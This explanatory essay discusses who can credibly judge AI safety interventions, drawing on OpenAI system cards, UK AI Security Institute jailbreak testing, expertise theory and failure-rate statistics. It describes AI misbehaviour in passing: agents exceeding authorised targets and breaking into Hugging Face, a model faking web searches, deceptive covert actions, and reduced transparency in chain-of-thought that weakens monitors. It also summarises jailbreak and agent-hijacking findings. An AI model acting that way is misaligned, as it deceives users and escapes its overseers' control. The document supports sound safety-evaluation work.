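# Who can credibly evaluate safety interventions on AI systems made by others

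## What is a safety intervention, and who judges it?

A safety intervention is a change to an AI system, its surroundings or its developer's practices that is meant to reduce harm. Examples include training a model to refuse requests for malware and barring staff from using a new model until it has passed certain tests. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic make many such changes for a major release and often describe them in a system card, a report published with the model.

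A company that makes an intervention usually tests it too, but it also wants to sell the model, so outside evaluators have come to matter. An evaluator is a person or organisation that tests a system or an intervention and reports the results. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, evaluators typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, while some examine a company's safety procedures instead. The field is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an estimate Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom gave NPR.

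Testing what a model can do is different from testing an intervention. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes the two in its report on third-party assessment. A capability assessment establishes whether a model could contribute to severe harm, while a mitigation assessment establishes how well the developer's countermeasures work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 that tests the most advanced models, reported a test of capability alone. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours to solve a simulated attack on a company network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute ran the test without the safeguards that normally stop a model from assisting in attacks, so the result is evidence about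 the model's skill but not about any safeguard.

### Five kinds of intervention

Some interventions change the model itself through training. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, can destroy a user's work when asked to clean up or revert files. OpenAI therefore trained its agents to undo their own changes after a long session while leaving the user's changes alone. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that GPT-5.5, its April 2026 model, did this much better than its predecessor in tests on long, difficult sessions. Because such a change is not a separate component, an outsider can examine it only through the model's behaviour or, with access, its internal workings.

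A safeguard is an intervention that operates while a model is in use, such as a filter on its outputs or a monitor of its actions. With GPT-5.5, for example, a fast classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) picks out conversations about cybersecurity. A second model then compares the response with a list of threat types and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk class. Such safeguards miss some cases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the version for GPT-5.6, which followed in July, caught 94.8 per cent of the biological cases and 80.6 per cent of the cyber cases in a deliberately hard test set.

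Monitoring and containment apply to agents, including those that a developer's own staff use. OpenAI uses a monitor to score its internal coding agents from 0 to 4 on how seriously their conduct departs from what the user or the company intended, and people review mainly the transcripts that score 3 or 4. On 21 real transcripts that staff had rated 3, the monitor gave a score of at least 3 in 97.6 per cent of its readings. To simulate misbehaviour that nobody had foreseen, the researchers then removed the description of a category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95 per cent of the level-3 cases at least a 2, but fewer than half of them a 3, so people might never have reviewed many of them. Containment means running an agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should keep it away from outside systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*,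 of November 2026, names this as the company's protection during research. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity.

An organisational practice changes how a developer works, not the model or the software around it. For GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model acts as its developers intend. The evaluation was "blocking", meaning that internal use had to wait until it was done. A practice like this works only if managers stick to it when they are in a hurry. To judge it, an outsider has to read records and talk to staff, because querying the model will not help.

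Some safety interventions repair a fault that someone has already found. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across many prohibited requests without redesign. While preparing GPT-5.6, OpenAI found a universal jailbreak through automated testing. With the safeguards running, it succeeded on 10.0 per cent of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. After the company added further protections, the figure fell to zero. The retest covered only this attack, so it doesn't show how well the protections would work against a variant.

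Interventions also burden legitimate users, and a fair assessment has to count that. On the most dangerous biology test requests, the flagship model of the GPT-5.6 family responded safely 94.3 per cent of the time, slightly down from 95.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. Between the same two models, the share of harmless biology requests handled without a needless refusal rose from 91.7 to 98.9 per cent. Whether this is an improvement depends on how one weighs a dangerous answer against a scientist turned away, a judgment that measurement can't settle.

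### Four acts, and who performs them

Debates about AI oversight often confuse four separate acts. Carrying out an intervention means making the change, such as retraining the model, building a filter or writing a rule. Prescribing one means telling the developer which change to make. Assessing one means finding out whether it does what its makers claim, and reporting the result. Deciding means judging whether the effect is good enough to allow people to use the system.

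A single company can do all of this alone, but OpenAI divided the work on GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. Its engineers implemented them. Advisers on the Cyber Frontier Risk Council told the company which kinds of security research the safeguards should leave open and which it might reserve for verified defenders. OpenAI used this advice in the design, so the advisers were prescribing, although they could not require the company to follow it. Outside testers assessed the result, and then an internal Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI describes the group's verdict as a recommendation and says the company makes the final decision.

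Evaluating safety interventions overlaps with prescribing them and with deciding how much risk to accept. The Frontier Model Forum lists "actionable recommendations" among the marks of an effective assessment, but a tester who recommends a particular fix has begun to prescribe. If the same tester later checks the fix, they are checking their own advice. The Forum also includes in mitigation assessment the question of whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is more a decision than a measurement.

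Several parties can perform these acts. The developer builds the system, and the deployer puts it into use for others. They may be the same company, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT, but a firm that builds its own product on an OpenAI model is only a deployer. Deployers can also contribute to safety, for example by attaching an identifier to each end user's requests so that OpenAI can act against one abuser without cutting off the whole firm.

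An auditor is an evaluator that checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard and gives a conclusion that others may rely on. A team that spends a week looking for holes in a filter is evaluating it, but is auditing only if it has a standard to apply and is prepared to state whether the developer meets it. An accreditor formally recognises an evaluator as competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. A regulator is a public authority that sets binding rules and enforces them. Not every government body is a regulator, and the UK institute acted only as an evaluator in the GPT-5.5 case.

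In other industries, people who check products against standards classify assessors by their relation to the product. A first party is the maker judging its own work. A second party is a buyer or user, such as a bank that tests a model before giving it to its staff. A third party is a body that neither made the intervention nor buys or uses the system. None of these positions guarantees a good assessment, since even a third party may lack skill or depend on the developer for income. Some outside work is also hard to classify. The Forum counts the use of outside specialists to extend a developer's own testing capacity as third-party assessment, although these specialists are close to doing the first party's work for it.

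### The GPT-5.5 safeguard case

In the GPT-5.5 system card, published on 23 April 2026, OpenAI rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, the level below "Critical" in its risk framework. The UK institute had tested the model's hacking ability before release, using one version close to the launch model and another that refused fewer requests. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours. The April card reports one success in ten attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which draws on the institute's own account, reports two, as does OpenAI's July card.

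So the safeguards mattered, especially because OpenAI was releasing the model to the general public. Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model of similar ability, to a small group of users. OpenAI instead relied on refusals and filters to keep users outside its vetted-access programme from getting the most dangerous help.

The institute tested those safeguards too, and found a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-turn requests with the model acting as an agent. Expert testers needed six hours to develop it. OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, but the institute could not verify that the final configuration worked because the version it had received had a configuration issue.

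The published accounts agree on this sequence but differ on which version had the configuration issue. OpenAI says it was the version "provided" to the institute, The Decoder says it was the "deployed version", and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* doesn't specify. A fault in the deployed version would have reached the public, while a faulty test copy would mean that the hand-over to the institute went wrong. OpenAI's first-hand wording points to the hand-over, and neither of the other accounts shows that users received a defective version.

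The card records "several updates" that OpenAI made after the institute's finding, but no retest in which the institute's jailbreak failed. Just below, it states that the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks "from these campaigns", but those were separate campaigns that OpenAI had run with other outside testers. At release, outsiders therefore knew that an earlier configuration had failed and that OpenAI had changed it, but they had to rely on the company's judgement about whether the change had fixed the fault.

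Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the updated safeguards were robust, and that a private company was "grading its own homework" and then making the final decision on release. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote it, allowed that the safeguards might be robust and that other measures, such as banning suspicious accounts, gave some extra protection. His criticism covers two separate acts, assessing the safeguards and deciding whether to release the model. A successful retest would have completed the assessment but left the decision with OpenAI. A regulator with the power to block the release could have stopped GPT-5.5, but would have had no better evidence for doing so.

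The process changed for the next release, GPT-5.6. OpenAI and the institute went through several rounds of testing and repair, and the institute could see the exact wording of the safety policy, the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. It found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each one the institute reported, but the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones. This doesn't prove that the April repair failed, but it makes it unwise to assume that a repair of this kind has worked until someone has checked.

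A credible judgement of a safety intervention depends on competence, access and independence. The institute's testers were clearly competent at finding faults, since they broke the safeguards in an afternoon, but that skill may not be enough to establish that a repaired safeguard is sound. The institute lacked access at the decisive moment because its test copy had the wrong configuration, and skill could not make up for that. Access also includes time. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, disclosed having four business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. Under the evaluators' own voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

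Independence is harder to observe than either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. The conditions can also conflict. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. Evaluators who work inside a developer, as staff of the consulting firm Accenture are to do at Anthropic, gain access by becoming closer to the company they judge.

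## Can someone who could not build a safeguard judge one?

The UK institute's testers broke OpenAI's filters without having built them. Many people who may assess safety interventions in future, such as auditors and public officials, will never have trained a model or designed a monitor. Doubt about whether such people can judge the work goes back at least to Plato. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) cites a passage in which Socrates asks how anyone could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

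A sceptic about outside evaluation could argue as follows:

1. Nobody can judge a safeguard without understanding how it works and how it might fail.
2. Only people who build safeguards have that understanding.
3. People who lack it can't make up for this by relying on builders, because they would need the same understanding to know which builder to believe.

If only people who could build a safeguard were able to judge one, most auditors and nearly every public authority could not do it, and the work would fall to the companies and a few of their former staff.

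### Understanding without practice

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue that a person can understand a field without doing its work. Their 2002 paper, *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, distinguishes two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, which here means designing and carrying out safety interventions. Interactional expertise is fluency in the field's language and reasoning, which a person gains through long contact with practitioners without learning to do the work.

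Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that an individual can acquire the language of surgery, and the understanding that comes with it, by spending enough time in conversation with surgeons, although a community could not develop that language if none of its members operated. They argue that conversation can make a person's technical judgements as good as a practitioner's, even though it won't teach that person to operate. They think peer review and the assessment of grant applications would be impossible otherwise, and they also cite sports coaches who don't play the sport.

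Collins tested the idea on himself. From the mid-1990s he spent about ten years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space-time. He says in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016) that he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. One physicist asked Collins and a second physicist in the field seven technical questions. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers with the names removed, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which was his, and the other two took him for the physicist.

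The conditions favoured Collins because the organisers allowed no mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. The result shows that he could reason in words about the physics, but not that he could have checked a derivation. This limit matters for AI evaluators because claims about a safeguard often rest on code and statistics.

A second test, in 2015, is closer to evaluation because it also examined how well people could mark other people's answers. Collins answered eight new questions, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. The markers did not know who had written which answer. They gave each answer 1 to 4 points, for a maximum total of 32.

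| Who answered | Average mark from four gravitational-wave physicists | Mark from Collins | Average mark from two social scientists outside the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 19 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 11 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 20 |

Collins marked more harshly than the specialists, but he separated the specialists' answers from the others just as clearly. The outside social scientists gave everyone about the same marks. General scientific training did not help much either. Two physicists from another university, who worked on optics and particle physics, gave the specialists an average of 22 and everyone else 18, and one marked almost at random. The test involved very few people, and Collins is an unusual case. Still, it suggests that a good machine-learning researcher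 who has never worked near safeguards may judge them worse than someone who has never built one but has spent years among people who do.

Such knowledge goes out of date. By 2015 Collins was attending about one meeting a year, and he marked the physicists wrong on a question about why one might build a detector underground. He believed the main reason was to get the detector's mirrors away from wind-driven changes in air density. Physicists had thought so ten years earlier but had since concluded that tiny seismic ripples in the ground mattered more. AI safeguards change within months, so an evaluator who loses touch with the field probably falls behind much faster.

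Not everyone accepts that people can come to understand a field deeply through talk alone. In a separate reply to two critics, Ribeiro and Lima, Collins (2016) describes them as either dismissing interactional expertise for lack of evidence or holding that all deep understanding must rest on practice. Research by Ribeiro seems to show that people with more practical experience understand a field better. Collins and Evans answer that such people also hear more of the field's talk, so the research can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of talk. They admit that their strongest claim, that a person can become as fluent as any practitioner through language alone, is a conjecture and may be wrong. But outside evaluation requires only that some non-builders understand enough to judge some things, and the marks that Collins gave are modest evidence that such people exist.

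Interactional expertise lets more people contribute, but the standard is still demanding: "what it's not is everybody", as Collins put it in Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You*. One test that Collins and Evans propose is whether a person knows, without a formal explanation, which publications the specialists take seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking his early claims of gravitational waves to gamma-ray bursts. The paper looked respectable to outsiders, but when Collins asked around, he found that he was the only person who had read it, because physicists no longer trusted Weber's results. An evaluator who knew AI safeguards only from papers and system cards could easily give weight to a result that practitioners had stopped believing.

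### Choosing whom to believe

An official who lacks even this fluency might rely on experts instead. The difficulty comes when the experts disagree, for instance when a developer's engineers say that a filter is sound and an outside tester says that it isn't. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts:

- how well each expert answers the other's arguments
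- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what third parties think of their expertise, including their formal credentials
- what interests or biases might influence them
- how often they have been right before.

Goldman thinks an expert's record may be the best of these. He calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't establish whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can. The same statement can move from one class to the other. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day could look up and see. If someone's predictions repeatedly come true, a novice who can check them has good reason to credit that person with expertise, even without sharing it. Evidence about an expert's interests is also fairly easy to get and can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new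 cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.

Counting experts is riskier than it looks. Suppose that H is the hypothesis that a safeguard works, and that experts X and Y both endorse it. In Goldman's Bayesian analysis, their joint endorsement should multiply a novice's odds on H by the product of two ratios:

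P(X endorses H, if H is true) / P(X endorses H, if H is false)

× P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)

If Y would agree with X just as readily when H is false, the second ratio equals 1 and Y's opinion adds no evidence to X's. This holds even if Y isn't certain to follow X. Ten consultants who all relied on the same system card might therefore provide little more evidence than one. Coady (2023), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the principle behind it is not true in general. Whoever is right about the principle, it makes sense to ask where each expert got the evidence.

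Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic about all of Goldman's criteria. A well-prepared debater can sound better than a real expert. Scientists properly depend on one another's work, so it takes detailed knowledge of a field to tell healthy agreement from herd behaviour. In lasting disputes, both sides can usually produce people with excellent credentials, and each can accuse the other of having something to gain. They may even disagree about which past predictions came true. Levy accepts that people use the criteria, but he thinks they use them to extend existing trust to new people and claims. Those who start out trusting the wrong sources will apply the same criteria and go on trusting those sources.

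This is a serious objection to letting officials who know nothing about safeguards assess them, but it applies less well to disputes that a demonstration can settle. Levy's main examples are long public controversies, such as the one over climate change, in which some parties work hard to confuse the evidence. He points out that a criterion that could easily resolve such a dispute would have done so already. A disagreement over a new filter may be only days old, so an easy test might still resolve it. When the UK institute reported its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI could try the attack itself, so it did not have to decide how far to trust the testers.

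Levy also grants that choosing between experts' answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out, because the person choosing can build on what the experts agree on. For example, an official might learn from both sides that a filter's main weakness is long conversations, and then ask for a test of that.

### When checking is easier than doing

The remaining premise, that nobody can judge a safeguard without understanding how it works, is plainly false for some kinds of work. An untrained person can't repair an air-conditioning system, but can watch a technician work on one and see it return to normal. Goldman, who gives this example, adds that the system must recover faster than untreated systems do. Without that comparison, the observer can't rule out that the fault cleared up by itself.

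A jailbreak is just as easy to check. Only experts could have developed the one for GPT-5.5, but anyone with the text of the attack and the right version of the system could have run it and read the result. When the answer to a prohibited request is harder to interpret, as in advanced biology, a specialist might have to confirm that the model gave real help.

Checking is not always so easy. Levy gives the example of a driver whose new brake pads work well. The driver knows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Comparing notes with friends won't answer that, because they drive differently and on different roads. Levy says that finding out whether a mechanic replaces pads too often would require a wide sample of drivers assigned to mechanics at random. The driver can see what happened after the repair but not what would have happened without it. Similarly,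 a company that sees little misuse after installing a misuse filter can't tell from that alone whether the filter worked, because there may have been few attackers in the first place.

Claims that something will not happen are harder still to judge. A single working jailbreak refutes the claim that a filter blocks every prohibited request, but a failed search for one shows only that these testers did not find one in the time they had. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the testers were and where they looked, and judging this takes a fair knowledge of how safeguards fail. So the sceptic's premise is wrong about many demonstrations of failure, but it has some force when the claim is that a safeguard is sound.

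### Five questions about an intervention

Judging an intervention involves at least five questions that call for different skills, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as one task.

Checking whether the developer carried out a safeguard mostly takes sound measurement and good records. An evaluator has to compare the version under test with the version in use and confirm that the filter is switched on. Greater skill at building filters would not have solved the configuration issue that the UK institute encountered with GPT-5.5. Checking organisational practices requires more fluency. With OpenAI's blocking evaluation for GPT-6 Astra, an outsider could confirm from dates in a log that staff waited, but would need interactional expertise to tell whether their tests seriously evaluated alignment.

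**Did it have the claimed effect?** If the claim is precise, careful measurement with suitable statistics can answer this question. But someone still has to choose a test that could expose a weakness, and that usually takes interactional expertise. For example, OpenAI tested its monitor by removing a category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions. Someone who had never built a monitor could have proposed that test, but they would have had to know that monitors may depend heavily on descriptions of the misbehaviour they look for. Testing filters also requires people who are good at attacking them, which is a different practical skill from building them.

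**Is the effect large enough?** Measurement can show what share of dangerous requests a filter catches, and people with interactional expertise can explain what an attacker might do with the answers that get through. How much of that risk to accept is not a technical question, and neither kind of expertise gives anyone a special right to answer it. Collins and Evans similarly divide a dispute into a technical phase, which belongs to those with relevant expertise, and a political phase, in which wider public interests count. They add that specialists may reasonably present the same uncertainty differently when lives are at stake. For example, a possibility too remote to justify more research in pure physics might justify caution if being wrong could cause cancer.

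**Will it last under new conditions?** Someone with interactional expertise can raise a doubt about this without being able to resolve it. In 2000 Collins argued heatedly with Barry Barish, director of LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors 4 kilometres long. Barish maintained that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the required level, so the extra length would supply the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a configuration the large detectors would need to get enough light. It had not. Barish agreed that the new configuration might bring new noise, but considered this a technical nuisance, not a fundamental obstacle.

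Collins drew on the arguments of a dissenting LIGO scientist to identify a relevant difference between the test and the real conditions, but he could not say how much noise would appear. Someone had to build the machine or do more experiments to find out. Similarly, an evaluator might notice that a developer had tested a filter only in short conversations before using it with agents that work for hours. That would be good grounds for demanding a new test, but not for predicting its result.

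Collins did not think his performance entitled him to a say in LIGO's decision. Barish had to act on his own judgement and take responsibility for it. But Collins suspected that interactional experts should have more influence where a scientific finding affects the public, because they may be quicker to expose uncertainties that specialists have come to accept. This reasoning applies to AI safeguards, which also affect the public.

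**Was a better option available?** The case for requiring contributory expertise is strongest for this question. An evaluator can rank two existing filters by measuring them, but for a filter that nobody has built, the evaluator has to estimate whether it would work, how much it would slow the system down and which legitimate users it would obstruct. People who have built similar safeguards are much better placed to make these estimates. An evaluator can consult them, but must then decide which of them to believe. Recommending the better option could also threaten the evaluator's independence.

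### Practitioners as judges

Courts have long had to decide who may judge skilled work. In US medical malpractice cases, jurors who are not doctors decide whether a doctor's treatment was good enough, usually with the help of expert witnesses. Some states require these witnesses to come from the defendant's own specialty. Under section 2169 of the Michigan Legislature's *Revised Judicature Act of 1961*, if the defendant is a specialist, a witness on the appropriate standard of care must have specialised in the same field at the time of the events. According to the State Bar of Michigan, if the defendant was board certified (recognised by a professional board as qualified in a specialty), the witness must be certified in that specialty too.

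A Michigan Senate committee said the purpose was to ensure that experts had "firsthand practical expertise" in the subject of their testimony. The reasoning is close to the sceptic's. A surgeon who has faced the same choices knows which risks a competent colleague would have accepted, while a doctor from another field may hold the defendant to an unrealistic standard or miss a lapse.

Other states have no such requirement and let the judge decide whether a witness has enough knowledge, training or experience to help the jury. A witness from a neighbouring specialty can testify, and the other side can challenge the mismatch in cross-examination. The main argument for this approach is that a witness's formal specialty is a poor measure of what they know. Goldman adds another argument, warning that a whole discipline may share a bias, which more witnesses from that discipline would not reveal.

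Michigan courts have disagreed about the rule. In *McDougall v Eliuk*, an appeals court held that it conflicted with the general rule of evidence on experts and that the legislature had intruded on the Supreme Court's powers. The statute survived, and according to the State Bar, courts have since held it to be substantive law. The statute has also been hard to apply. A 2019 Michigan Court of Appeals opinion criticised an earlier decision, *Woodard*, for assuming that a doctor can practise only one specialty at a time. In a later case about nose surgery, the patient's expert spent roughly 90 per cent of his time on medical operations and 10 per cent on cosmetic ones, and the appeal concerned which specialty should count. According to Buchanan Firm's *Michigan Supreme Court Clarifies Standard of Care for Expert Medical Witnesses*, Justice Elizabeth Welch objected that *Woodard* had treated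 subspecialties as specialties, although the statute never mentions them.

The wording of the Michigan rule is narrower than the sceptic's argument. It restricts testimony on the standard of care, which is largely about what a competent specialist would have done instead and so resembles the question of whether a better option was available. It doesn't require a surgeon to establish which operation took place or whether the patient recovered. A similar rule for AI might require experience of building safeguards from anyone who testifies that a developer should have chosen a different one, while leaving other evaluators free to test whether the chosen one worked. Even this limited rule would make independent witnesses hard to find at present. Medicine has many practitioners in each specialty who have never worked with the defendant, whereas much of the experience of protecting the most advanced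 models lies with a handful of companies and their former staff.

Practical experience does not guarantee good judgement either, especially of one's own work. In the 2015 test, the specialists gave Collins's answers 25 points. Collins gave them 28, although he recognised only two as his own. He attributed the difference to people writing what they already believe to be right. Builders of safeguards have the same difficulty, because they tend to test for the failures they had in mind during design. Researchers have often reported that their published defences for AI models held up well, and others have then broken those defences with attacks the original researchers had not tried.

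## How can an outsider test whether an intervention works?

An outsider who only repeats a developer's tests will probably miss the same failures the developer missed. In a fuller test, the evaluator states the claim being tested, obtains the system with and without the intervention, measures the difference, searches for failures the developer did not test for, and checks for side effects. After any repair, the evaluator tests again with material the developer has not seen.

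### Stating the claim

Suppose a developer claims that a new filter stops its model from helping people write malware. Before testing that claim, an evaluator has to settle what counts as help, which products the filter protects and how often it may fail. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends that third-party evaluators define precisely what a test measures before running it and acknowledge what it leaves out. The guide, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the shared advice of nine countries and the European Union. It mostly concerns capability tests and doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, but the advice applies to those attacks too.

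The measured rate of deception can depend heavily on how the evaluator defines it. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, first measured a covert-action rate of 57 per cent on one coding task. The rate fell to 2.1 per cent when Apollo adopted a stricter definition of deception. If a developer had retrained the model between the two analyses, an outsider could easily have attributed the drop to the retraining.

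### Comparing the system with and without the intervention

Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 malware requests to a model protected by a filter and gets 30 harmful answers. To measure what the filter contributed, the evaluator has to send the same requests with the filter off. If the model then gives 600 harmful answers, the filter prevented 95 per cent of them. If it gives 32, the filter did almost nothing, and the low figure comes from the model's own refusals or its limited ability to help with malware.

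Outsiders can compare a model with and without its mitigations only if the developer gives them the unprotected version. OpenAI has sometimes done so, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It gave outside organisations early versions of GPT-5, some with fewer mitigations, and the organisations working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested the model with and without its mitigations. OpenAI also let biology specialists use a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests. These tests were meant to find out what the models could do, but an evaluator could compare the same versions to measure the effect of the mitigations.

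An evaluator can't switch off a change made through training, so they need a copy of the model from just before the training or, better, two copies that the developer trained identically except for the intervention. Developers more often publish comparisons between successive models. OpenAI reports that, in a test inspired by the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But the two models differ in many ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from its initial training data to the grading of its later training. The comparison is evidence that Astra behaves better on this test, but it can't show which change was responsible.

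Once the evaluator has both versions, they should give each the same requests, several times because a model's answers vary, and judge all the answers by the same criteria. Ideally, the graders don't know which version wrote each answer. If another AI model does the grading, people should check a sample of its grades. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), outsiders who rerun a developer's tests may find mistakes in the original procedure, or find that small changes in a prompt's wording alter the result.

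### How much a clean result proves

Now suppose that the evaluator sends n malware requests through the filter and gets no harmful answers. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

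p ≈ 3/n

Three hundred trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 support a claim of below 0.1 per cent. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) at OpenAI use the same arithmetic in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They calculate that a failure with a true rate of about 0.003 per cent has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

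For a popular product, these rates can still allow many failures:

| Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures per day at the bound, with a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column gives an upper bound, so the true failure rate could be much lower or even zero. But the evaluator needs more evidence to claim a tighter bound. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

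Tests of long tasks often have far fewer trials. In the UK institute's December 2026 test without safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If the institute had also made 12 attempts with the safeguards on and every one had failed, the contrast would have been striking, but the upper bound on the model's success rate would still have been about 22 per cent. (With so few trials the exact formula is better than 3/n.)

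Developers can run many more trials of short conversations, but they may still miss very rare failures. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, without counting its other safeguards. At a million outputs a day, about 466 would violate the policy. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is just under 10 per cent. With a million conversations a day, users would encounter the failure about once every ten days.

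These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose that the 300 clean trials were 30 requests, each reworded ten times. If the filter always treats the ten versions alike, the evaluator has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10 per cent. The right figure probably lies between 1 and 10 per cent, but the evaluator can't tell where without seeing any failures. The bound also applies only to the kind of use that the evaluator sampled, so three thousand clean trials with short English chats are weak evidence about an agent that works for hours.

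Deliberate attackers cause a more serious problem, because they don't choose requests at random. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Even if every attempt had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures. Once one attacker finds a reliable jailbreak, anyone who copies it may succeed nearly every time.

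A claim about attackers should state how much effort an attack takes. In some of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI gives an attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists all of them. The UK institute has measured how long its testers need to find a universal jailbreak. Between generations of models, the time rose from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold improvement, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The added time is a benefit, but the testers could still bypass every system in some way. Measuring the failure rate in ordinary use would not have revealed either the improvement or the remaining vulnerabilities.

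### Searching for failures the developer did not test

An outside team can find failures by combining weaknesses that look harmless separately. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tested ChatGPT Agent. The team found two new security vulnerabilities but at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the systems the agent could access and impersonate the user on other websites. The team needed expertise in cybersecurity and agents, but not knowledge of how to build ChatGPT Agent.

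Other failures appear in ordinary use without any attacker. A developer can look for these by sampling its users' conversations, which outsiders usually can't see. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether public conversations could be used instead. They took about 100,000 from WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. They compared the rates of bad behaviour in these replies with those in OpenAI's private data.

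For three recent models, the estimates from WildChat were on average within a factor of about three of the real rates. The method also revealed "calculator hacking", a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. An outsider could use this method to roughly estimate rates of misbehaviour in ordinary chat, but shouldn't rely on it for agents.

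### Side effects and repairs

The evaluator should also check for side effects. For a malware filter, this means sending harmless programming requests to the model with and without the filter and counting how many each version refuses. An intervention may also change other safety properties. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, but also less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Monitors rely on that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. The safety training may not have caused the change in the chain of thought, but an evaluator who tested only for jailbreaks would have missed it.

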